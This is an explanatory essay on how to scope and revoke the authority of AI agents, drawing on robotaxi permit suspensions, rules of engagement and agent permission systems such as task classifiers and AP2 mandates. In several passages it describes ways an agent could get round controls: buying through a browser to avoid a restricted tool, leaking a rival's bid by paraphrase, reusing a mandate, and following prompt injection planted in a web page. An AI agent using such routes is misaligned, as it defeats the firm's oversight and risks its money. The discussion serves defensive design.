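The department gave two reasons for the order: the car's behaviour indicated that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge their safety in time. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) likewise listed both misrepresentation and unsafe performance among the legal grounds. The suspension covered Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, but Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

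### Waymo loses freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety agency, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. After each set of events, Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving. The company blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. The recall report dates the first return to freeways to June 25, while *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

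The fix did not stop the incursions. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Its spokesman called the freeway operations an imminent hazard and, as Popa quotes him, said the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo told the Associated Press that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

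City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week by Waymo's count. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the five areas that had them. The company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has given no timeline for lifting the ban (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and the pause was still in place on November 30, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

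The order did not stop rides on city streets, but it stopped every driverless ride on freeways, including the many that would never have met a construction crew. A ban on work zones alone would have been narrower, but cars that sometimes fail to recognise a work zone cannot reliably obey a ban on entering one. The cars could identify freeways because they are on the map, so in effect the department banned them from freeways to keep them out of work zones that they could not always recognise.

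### Concealment and local faults

The two cases suggest removing the permit holder if it has been dishonest, but removing only the operating condition if the holder lacks competence just in that condition.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Moved with a pedestrian under the car | Entered freeway work zones; tried to pass a police traffic break |
| Injury | A pedestrian, whose injuries the car may have made worse | None on US 101, according to Waymo |
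| Disclosure | Left the second movement out of its first account | Had reported the spring incidents in a federal recall |
| What the DMV removed | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| What continued | Testing with a safety driver | City service |

A good argument for the rule is that a narrowed permit still depends on the holder to keep its vehicles inside the new limits and to supply the data the regulator needs to decide whether to lift them. The regulator can't count on a company to do either if it has left part of an accident out of its account. Concealment also delays the regulator's response. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and didn't have the full video for the first 11. It restricted Waymo six days after the US 101 incident.

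But the cases differ in too many other ways to establish the rule. Cruise's fault could recur on any street where a pedestrian ended up under a car, so no single road type was worth removing. The DMV reasoned similarly in its order. Although the crash happened under Cruise's deployment permit, the department also suspended the driverless testing permit because the test cars might behave in the same way. The unsafe behaviour alone might have been enough for the suspension, even if Cruise had shown the whole video at once.

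The rules had also changed. In 2023 the department's statement mentioned only its power to suspend or revoke permits, whereas the 2026 rules spell out a range of partial restrictions. A regulator with those rules in 2023 might have considered a partial restriction. The 2026 rules also don't tie dishonesty to a particular penalty. Under § 228.24, misrepresenting safety information and posing an imminent hazard are both grounds for immediate suspension, revocation or restriction, and the department chooses among them.

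The DMV's order to Waymo covered only California, and the company chose to stop elsewhere, so its nationwide pause is little evidence of how far a permit restriction reaches. The pause came after the order, so it can't explain why the order was mild, though Waymo's willingness to restrict itself in the spring may have helped. Cruise was not removed entirely, because the DMV let it keep the one permit that required a person in the driver's seat, which is itself an operating condition.

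The rule is still a reasonable default for someone who writes grants. A principal can narrow a grant if it knows which condition triggers the fault and trusts the records that will show whether the narrowing works. Otherwise, it should withdraw the whole grant. If the purchasing assistant overpays only when prices are in a foreign currency, the firm can remove foreign-currency orders from the grant and keep the rest. But if the assistant has reported deliveries that never arrived, its other reports are suspect too, and the firm should suspend it until staff have checked them against the suppliers' records.

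### Describing a domain for software agents

The surroundings of a car are hard to describe, but engineers have agreed on many of the categories, such as road type and weather. Those of a software agent are more varied. A purchasing assistant meets web pages, emails, price lists and other companies' agents, and any of them can change without notice. Some of the vehicle conditions nevertheless have plausible counterparts:

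| Condition on a vehicle permit | Counterpart for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Type of road | Approved suppliers' catalogues, but not the open web |
| Geographical area | Suppliers in listed countries |
| Maximum speed | Orders per hour |
| Days and hours | Times when a buyer is on duty |
| Make and model | Version of the AI model and its tools |
| Listed restrictions | No payment if the supplier's bank details have changed |

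In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains to AI in general. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks properly in the abstract. Once developers state the conditions in which a system should work, they and their auditors can look for hazards that arise there and for ways the system might leave those conditions. She also distinguishes safety from meeting a specification, since a system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm. The purchasing assistant's domain should therefore reflect both where it fills orders correctly and where the firm has looked for possible harm.

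Khlaaf's account of software failure helps explain why revoking operating conditions is useful. Hardware parts often fail at random, but software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause which only a change to the design or something similar will remove. Every copy of the software shares that cause, so when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day, taking any one of them off the road would have achieved very little. Revoking the condition protects against the fault in every copy while engineers work on it.

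A domain must also say how common its conditions are, if anyone is to test the system properly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that identifies 95 percent of cats correctly but only 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and gets 86 percent. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the figure is 90.7 percent. Both testers covered the whole domain, but neither sample was representative of it. In general,

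overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

where each p is the share of cases that a condition accounts for, and each a is the accuracy in that condition. Suppose the purchasing assistant handles 98 percent of domestic orders correctly and 80 percent of foreign ones. A test with nine domestic orders for every foreign one would give 96.2 percent. If half the real orders are foreign, the true figure is 89 percent, and removing foreign orders from the domain would raise it to 98.

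Wiesbrock proposes describing a domain as a structured list of conditions with probabilities attached. The modeller enters how often each condition occurs and how some depend on others, as temperature depends on season. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities, and testers draw their cases from the resulting distribution. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. California requires manufacturers to test "throughout" the domain, which means covering its conditions, so a manufacturer could comply with very few miles near roadworks.

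Applying this to software agents would be harder. A railway can count how often it snows, but a firm has little idea how often a supplier's web page will contain instructions planted by an attacker, and attackers can plant more as soon as they learn that it works. For conditions like these, a firm would do better to test the assistant against deliberate attacks than to rely on an average over typical orders.

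### Detecting the exit

A purchasing assistant may have no sign that it has left its domain. An email with new bank details looks much the same whether it comes from the supplier or from a fraudster. A firm that asks the assistant to judge is relying on the ability that may have failed, as with the cars that didn't recognise roadworks.

The firm should therefore prefer conditions that a separate program can check, even when they are cruder than the ones it cares about. For example, "suppliers on the list that procurement approved, using the bank account on file" is a better condition than "trustworthy suppliers". It will exclude some honest suppliers, much as the freeway ban excluded safe trips, but software can enforce it before any payment goes out. Armesto and Kolb's limit on the age of seat-availability data is another such condition. If the program can't check a condition, for example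 because the supplier list is offline, it should treat the assistant as outside its domain.

A system that leaves its domain need not stop all work. Waymo's software update makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The purchasing assistant could similarly fall back to searching and drafting when a check fails, as it would after a change of model. Stopping outright is not always safe, since it may leave an order half placed.

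The firm's record of each order should include the version of the supplier list, how old the price was and the result of each check. If the firm kept records only around visible failures, as a crash recorder does, it would miss an order that went to an unapproved supplier and arrived on time. An auditor would want to know about that order because it reveals a failed limit before the failure causes a loss.

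## Authorising classes of action, as rules of engagement do

Operating conditions restrict where and when a holder may act. A principal can also define a grant by the kind of act it allows, as the purchasing firm does with its rule for small orders of office supplies. Armed forces do much the same with rules of engagement, which list kinds of act, such as firing warning shots or boarding a ship, and state when a force may carry them out.

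### A menu of measures

Governments keep most of their operational rules secret. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) compiled the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* to give students and multinational forces an unclassified menu of rules that they could share and any country could adapt. Each numbered series covers one activity, and its options often range from a ban to a general permission. For warning shots, a drafter can choose rule 23A to prohibit them, 23B to permit them near specified elements, 23C to permit them to enforce specified instructions, or 23D to permit them generally. Some activities are divided further, so that compliant, non-compliant and opposed boardings of a ship each need their own authorisation.

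Rules of engagement limit what a force may do on its missions, but the missions are assigned separately. An operations order might send a ship to patrol a strait, while the rules determine what the crew may do to the vessels they meet there. The rules can therefore stay in force when the tasks change, and a commander can change a rule without rewriting every task.

Every set of rules of engagement must cover certain subjects, including self-defence, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the drafter prohibits the activity. This makes gaps easier to notice. A firm could similarly require every grant of authority to an AI agent to have an entry on spending money, sending information outside the firm and deleting data.

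Drafters still can't foresee every act, so the rules need a default. Under the handbook's restrictive approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for a measure the rules don't address, apart from self-defence. The US standing rules for operations abroad have the opposite default. The 2005 text released by the Department of Defense (2023) describes them as "permissive in nature", and commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a supplemental measure restricts it. For most duties on US territory, the same document requires the defence secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic it doesn't approve.

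A permissive default lets a force respond to situations nobody planned for. The same default is riskier for an AI agent, because someone may connect a new tool without revisiting the rules, and the agent could then use it immediately.

### Holding a measure back

Commanders can tighten the rules on their own authority but cannot let their forces exceed them. US commanders at every level may restrict rules that the defence secretary has approved, if they notify the secretary as soon as practicable. Without that notice, superiors might plan an operation around authority that the troops no longer have.

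A senior commander can also keep control of a rule after issuing it. This "retained rule", as the handbook calls it, stays dormant until the named authority activates it for a single case, a period, an area or a mission. The US rules have a comparable division between supplemental measures 001 to 099, which cover actions that need the defence secretary's approval, and measures 100 to 599, which commanders can use to limit force. Staff can work out the wording of a retained rule in advance and release it quickly. The purchasing firm, for example, could write a rule for emergency purchases after a warehouse fire and let only the head of procurement activate it, for a week at a time.

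Self-defence is separate from these permissions. US unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, but they may limit individual self-defence by their members. Under the handbook, the right of self-defence is unlimited unless a rule expressly limits it, and countries differ on whether a commander may limit it. An AI agent has no such right, and the nearest equivalent in a firm is a standing exception for emergencies, such as letting any agent freeze a company card that appears to be stolen.

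Rules of engagement cannot authorise what the law of war forbids. That law prohibits attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets that can be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The first question on the handbook's model checklist for an attack is whether the rules authorise it. Nine more follow, including questions about no-strike lists and whether another target would offer the same advantage with less risk to civilians. Even a target that passes them all must be reassessed if circumstances change. A firm's permissions have the same limit, since a rule that lets an agent email customers does not override privacy law.

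### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders can change one class of action for every unit at once. They set a weapons control status, which determines when units may fire at aircraft. A firm could do the same for payments:

| Status | When an air-defence unit may fire | When any of the firm's agents may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | In self-defence or on a direct order | When a named manager orders the payment |
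| Tight | At targets positively identified as hostile | When the payee and bank account match the approved list |
| Free | At targets not positively identified as friendly | When the payee is not on a blocked list |

Under weapons free, a unit may fire on an aircraft it can't identify, but under weapons tight it may not. Similarly, a blocked list allows purchases from a new supplier, while an approved list doesn't until the supplier is added.

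A change of status affects only firing, so radar crews keep tracking aircraft under weapons hold. Similarly, if a faulty update makes several of the firm's agents overpay, the finance department can put all payments on hold while the agents continue to collect quotations. Collateral stoppage is then confined to payments, though every sound payment waits along with the faulty ones. The firm has to enforce the status at the point where payments leave the firm, because if the status is only in each agent's instructions, an agent that misses the change will keep paying.

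A hold does not rule out self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. Self-defence may or may not extend to defending others.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Rules of engagement also apply to weapons that can select targets without a human operator. The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. In a letter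 to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow for termination.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts certain classes. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the 2023 version exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The safety of this exemption depends partly on how well such a system can distinguish people from equipment.

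Other limits are set by policy alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use, in which an operator selects the targets. A policy change could therefore expand what these weapons do without any modification to the weapons themselves.

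As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the policy around it has been changing quickly. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Gallego asked in his letter how the department would manage the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline was September 3, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued a new text.

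### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They saw what appeared to be a missile coming at them, got no reply to an electronic identity check, and fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

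The board traced the error to several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on types from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working without its own communications equipment, which was still in transit, so its crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. On April 2 another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

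Permission to fire at incoming missiles is sensible, but in these cases whether it applied depended on how the target was classified. A stricter weapons control status might not have saved the Tornado, because units may fire in self-defence even under weapons hold, and an aircraft that looks like an incoming missile falls under that exception. A firm should be similarly careful with emergency exceptions, because an agent that mistakes an ordinary event for an emergency is no longer bound by the usual limits.

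Misclassification is especially troublesome when real targets are rare. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed the Patriot's performance, compared about 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missile engagements. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be false.

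Rules of engagement can address this by specifying the evidence required for an identification. The Sanremo menu lets a drafter require visual identification alone, visual identification plus a number of other means, or a combination from a list of thirteen means that includes thermal imaging, electronic identification and flight path. A drafter can also ban the use of information from a particular source. Two kinds of evidence are much better than one only if each is informative. In the Tornado's case, the missing reply seemed to confirm what the flight path suggested, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also fail to reply.

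The purchasing firm faces a milder version of the problem if its stationery supplier also sells gift cards. Software that classifies orders by supplier would count the cards as office supplies. Thieves like gift cards because they are easy to resell. The grant should therefore define the class by an approved list of product codes and exclude any product without a code.

A grant can also fail when the target belongs to the permitted class. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy a category of target, propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone flew without any link to its operators, so they could not withdraw the permission after launch.

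### Allow, ask and deny

AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a search, edit a file, send a payment and so on. A program outside the model can compare each call with a list of rules before it goes through, and then allow it, deny it or ask a person. For the purchasing firm, the list might include these rules:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Search an approved supplier's catalogue | Allow |
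| Order office supplies below $500 from an approved supplier | Allow |
| Place any other order | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Deny |

When several rules match an action, the strictest should apply. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, which overrides an allow rule. Adding a broad permission therefore can't accidentally cancel an existing ban.

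A check can also examine the details of a call. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, Progent tests conditions on a call's arguments, such as the amount or the recipient, and requires approval before the agent's permissions expand. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from. This matters because a bank account number from a fraudster's email looks as valid in a payment request as one from the firm's supplier file.

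### Tool names and effects

The firm usually cares about an action's effect, but the easiest rule to write is one about a tool's name. Suppose the firm's software asks a buyer for approval before every call to a tool named "place_order", but lets the assistant use a web browser freely to compare prices. If the buyer is slow to answer, the assistant can open the supplier's online shop, fill a basket and check out with the saved card. It has then made a purchase without calling the restricted tool, and the log contains only permitted clicks.

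A rule that the assistant must ask before committing the firm's money would cover both routes. It is harder to enforce, because the firm can't tell from a click alone how much money it commits. The firm needs a check that every purchase must pass through, such as one at the card issuer, which can see the amount and the payee whichever tool the assistant used.

Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that work closer to the effect of an action. AC4A maps an application's operations to the permissions they require, ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a browser sends, and AgentBound confines the programs that provide tools to the agent. These controls can cover routes that a check on tool calls would miss, but each depends on accurately matching the firm's policy to what the control can observe. For example, the request that completes a purchase may look quite different from one online shop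 to another. Rules on tool names remain useful as a simple first filter, backed by a strict limit on spending.

### When people approve everything

An "ask" rule is useful only if the person looks at the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and warned that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. The company introduced an automatic mode in which a classifier makes some of these decisions instead of the user.

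Judging whether users are careless requires knowing how often they approve requests they should refuse. The overall approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, a user who approved 93 percent of all requests might have caught all the harmful ones or none.

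In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is reasonable for file edits, which they can undo, but it is a poor way to supervise payments.

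A firm can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a request that they ought to refuse, with a safeguard so that approving it has no effect. It can also reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that automatically allow routine requests and deny those that reviewers would never approve. Prudentia, another system in the survey, gives the agent the policies while it is planning, so the agent makes fewer unnecessary requests for approval.

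The wording of the prompt also matters, because "Pay $480 to an account we have never used" is more informative than a tool's name followed by a string of arguments. The payment must then match what the person approved. SUDP, a protocol in the same survey, ties the approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches, so the agent can't obtain approval for one payment and make another.

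### Permitted acts with a forbidden result

Even perfect checks on single calls can miss a harmful sequence, as they do with split purchases. Suppose the assistant may read suppliers' confidential quotations and email suppliers. It needs both permissions for its work, but together they let it tell one bidder what another has offered.

A program can look for such sequences by keeping a history of calls and checking each new call against it. For example, a rule could bar an agent that has opened a quotation from emailing any other bidder until the firm has awarded the contract. Several systems that Zhou and Zhang survey use similar methods. SEAgent searches for patterns in a graph of agents' interactions, while Bounded Agents records each session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations.

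The rule against emailing other bidders would also stop harmless messages, such as a question about delivery dates. A system like VIGIL, which checks how values pass from one call to the next, could allow a narrower rule that no email may contain a figure from another bidder's quotation. The narrower rule would block fewer harmless messages but would be easier to get round. The assistant could write that the supplier "would need to come down by about a tenth", which reveals the rival's price without copying any figure.

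History checks also depend on having the whole history. If the assistant saves a summary of the quotations in a shared folder and a different agent uses it a week later, a monitor that covers only one session will not detect the problem. The guarantee that Bounded Agents offers against forbidden combinations also assumes that the system decides on calls one at a time. If two calls arrive together and the software checks them in parallel, each may pass because the other is not in the history yet.

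Finally, a firm can forbid a combination only if someone has thought of it. With 40 tools there are 1,560 ordered pairs of different tools and 59,280 ordered sequences of three, even ignoring what the calls contain. A firm can't review them all, so it would do better to start from the few results that would cause serious harm and work backwards to the permissions that make them possible. For the quotations, the simplest solution is to let one agent read them and give it no means of contacting suppliers. It can pass the winning bidder's name to the agent that writes the emails, which can write them without seeing a rival's price.

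## Authorising one task at a time

Authority granted for a task, such as furnishing the new branch office, lasts only as long as the work, while the purchasing firm's rule on small orders of office supplies applies all year, whether or not anyone has asked for any.

### Least privilege and why firms settled for roles

Task grants are the most direct way to apply least privilege, which limits the damage from an error or a hijacked account. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. In 1997 Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu extended it in a family of models for task-based authorisation, in which a system activates a permission when the work reaches the step that needs it and withdraws it when that step ends.

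Most organisations gave out permissions by role instead. A new accounts clerk received every permission that accounts staff might need and kept them all until changing jobs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this to the staff time and coordination needed to change a person's permissions for every task. An AI agent's task usually arrives as written text, so a program can read it and set the permissions in well under a second.

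Task grants can also distinguish between acts that a role would treat alike. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, points out that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. The purchasing assistant has to send a furniture dealer a floor plan to get a quotation for fitted desks, but it has no reason to send one when comparing paper prices.

### Noyan's experiment

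Noyan tested whether software can work out the permissions a task needs from the request alone. The 600 office tasks come from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), and are set in a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions, and some include typos or end-of-quarter emergencies. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of 15 possible. The labels closely matched an expert review of 60 tasks.

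The 15 permissions fall into three risk tiers. Reading a database is in the highest tier, exporting a file is in the middle one, and reading an uploaded file is in the lowest. Noyan gave the tiers weights of 3, 2 and 1. With four permissions in the top tier, eight in the middle and three at the bottom, an agent that holds everything has a weighted exposure of

4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 31

Two filters then reduce this exposure. The role limit removes whatever the department is never allowed to use. The task classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, reads the request and estimates how likely it is to need each permission. In the recommended setting, it grants a high-risk permission only at a confidence of 0.8, a middle one at 0.6 and a low-risk one at 0.4. The agent has no part in the decision, so it can't argue for more access. On the 100 tasks held back for testing, the results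 were:

| Filter | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limit | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The choice of weights made little difference. If every permission counts equally, role limits remove 23.7 percent, and role limits and the classifier together remove 84.1 percent. On an average task, the agent goes from 15 permissions to between 11 and 12 with role limits, and to between two and three with both. Starting from 15 makes these reductions look larger, because few firms would give every agent all 15 permissions. The classifier removed 78.3 percent of what role limits left.

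"Exposure removed" also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. Noyan had therefore required in advance that fewer than 10 percent of tasks lose a needed permission and that precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were needed, be at least 0.90. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915, but 21 percent of tasks lost a permission they needed. With 100 test tasks, the true rate is plausibly between 14 and 30 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the miss. Role limits blocked a needed permission in two more tasks.

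No other setting met both parts of the standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model working from six examples, withheld a needed permission in only 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. A fixed list of approved recipients for outside email lowered the trained classifier's rate to 18 percent. Noyan blames much of the remaining error on coarse permissions, such as a single permission to read any database, sensitive or not. That explains the excess grants well, since a quarter of them involved that one permission. It explains the missing permissions less well, because they were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15.

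An experiment on invented tasks can show that written requests contain a good deal of information about the permissions they need, and that a role gives an agent much more access than most of its tasks use. The gap here is wide enough that some of it would probably remain in a real company. The exact percentages are less likely to hold there, because the classifier was tested on the same six departments it was trained on, and real staff write requests such as "same as last time, but for Leeds". No agent carried out the tasks, so the experiment can't show how many would have failed for lack of a permission and how many an agent could have finished another way. Every request was legitimate, so the 84.4 percent measures how much access the filters removed, not how many attacks they would have stopped.

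If the purchasing firm gave its agents 200 tasks a day and had the same failure rate, about 46 of those tasks would lack a permission. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode for this situation. The agent keeps every permission its role allows, while the software logs each use of a permission that the classifier would have withheld. The firm could run this mode for a few months and use its own requests to correct the classifier before enforcing it.

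### Permission for the exact call

Noyan's classifier determines which tools an agent may use for a task, but not what the agent may do with them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to close that gap in *Beyond OAuth*. OAuth is the usual standard for letting an application act on someone's account. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can typically offer only a general permission to make transfers. A cap of $500 per payment would help, but the agent could still transfer $499 instead of $100.

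In the PAuth system, each online service receives the written task and works out the call it should expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects a payment to Citi equal to the balance divided by four, and Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 goes through. A payment of $101, or one to anybody else, prompts a question to the user.

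PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' benchmark and blocked all 634 improper calls. Those calls changed an amount or recipient, substituted a tool or skipped a condition, which are the departures PAuth is designed to catch. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. The result is good evidence that software can enforce a precise task. PAuth doesn't help much with a vague request such as "sort out the chairs". Every service involved would also need a language model that could translate the task.

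### The life of a task grant

The signed purchase mandate that AP2 defines for shopping agents shows the stages of a task grant. The first stage is to turn the user's request into permissions. In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts the terms and the user approves them on a screen run by software that involves no language model. If the user will be away when the purchase happens, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first repeat back its understanding of what to buy.

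The second stage is to issue a credential that works only for this task. In the documentation's example, the agent may buy one specified pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The credential expires after an hour and is tied to the agent's key. When the agent finds the sneakers at $199, it signs that purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the user's limits. If their software doesn't recognise a type of limit, they must treat the check as failed.

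AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. That may be months if, for example, a user wants to buy shoes once the price drops below $100. The credential that moves the money doesn't have to last that long. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows its release to the merchant only after a final purchase has passed verification, and ties it to that purchase. A firm can handle other long tasks the same way, by issuing credentials that last for minutes, rather than the standing credentials of a named agent, under a grant that lasts for weeks.

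In the third stage, the agent may pass part of the task to a sub-agent. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover this, so whoever drafts the grant has to supply the rule. The sub-agent should receive only the part of the permission that its share of the work requires, and its permission should end no later than the main agent's.

Finally, the grant expires. After a successful purchase, the agent gets a signed receipt and reduces the scope of the mandate, often to nothing. But although AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, it relies partly on the agent not to present the same mandate for a second purchase while the first is pending. Payment companies may reject the duplicate but aren't required to. The purchasing firm should therefore have its card provider or its own payment software count the purchases made under each mandate. The firm also needs a rule for work that continues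 after the task ends, such as a delivery still on its way.

Task grants work well for both revocation and audit when the tasks are small. Cancelling the furniture job doesn't interrupt the assistant's other work. But if an update makes the assistant overpay on every job, the firm has to cancel them all, which is slower than switching off the whole agent. A signed mandate gives an auditor the terms that applied to each purchase, which an ordinary card record doesn't include. Outsiders may soon be able to see such terms more easily. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, now owns AP2 and is continuing the work. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to look up what the consumer authorised.

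### Vague tasks and planted instructions

A task grant is only as precise as the description of the task. "Get the Leeds office ready for Monday" might mean ordering desks, hiring cleaners or paying an overdue electricity bill. If the software grants permissions for every plausible reading, the agent's permissions become very broad. If it picks one reading, the agent may be unable to do what the user meant. Sharma and colleagues suggest having the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. Under AP2, a merchant that can't tell which product the user wants can similarly bring the user back to confirm.

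Attackers can exploit the same step. Suppose the assistant reads a dealer's web page that contains a hidden instruction to buy gift cards. If the firm has already fixed the task's permissions, the assistant can waste money only on the approved dealers' goods and within the furniture budget. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such instructions, and it uses signed limits to cap the damage. But if a buyer pastes a dealer's email containing hidden text into the request, that text becomes part of the task description, and the classifier may grant whatever permissions the attacker wants. In Noyan's design, role limits still cap the damage, which is a good reason to keep them even though they added almost nothing to the measured result.

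The firm should derive permissions from the user's own words before the agent reads anything from outside. AP2 is vulnerable here because the agent drafts the mandate, possibly after visiting web pages. The main defence is then the user's review of the approval screen, and users are as likely to read it inattentively as any other approval prompt.

### Needs found midway

Even a clearly requested task can turn out to need permissions that nobody expected. The assistant may discover halfway through the furniture job that the dealer wants a deposit by bank transfer, when the grant covers only card payments. Noyan's first paper assumes that tasks don't come to need further permissions in this way, and the later one leaves the problem open.

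Granting extra permissions in advance would avoid the interruption, but agents tend to use what they are given. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. The paper proposes letting an agent's authority change as the work proceeds, while making more consequential changes harder to obtain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for any escalation.

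A small amendment can widen a grant more than it appears to. The payments company Dakota gives each payee under a mandate a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total the assistant can spend. If the furniture grant allows $2,000 for each of three dealers, the assistant can spend $6,000. Adding a fourth dealer raises that to $8,000, even though the limit per dealer hasn't changed. Dakota therefore lets the user remove payees freely, but requires an overall ceiling before the user can add a payee. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

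The purchasing firm could apply the same principle to every change. The assistant could give up a permission at any time without asking, but would need a person's approval to gain one. Its request should state what it has already done and why the original grant was not enough. The firm should record the amendment as a new version with its own start time. Otherwise, an auditor checking a bank transfer made in March will find a grant that seems to have always allowed it.

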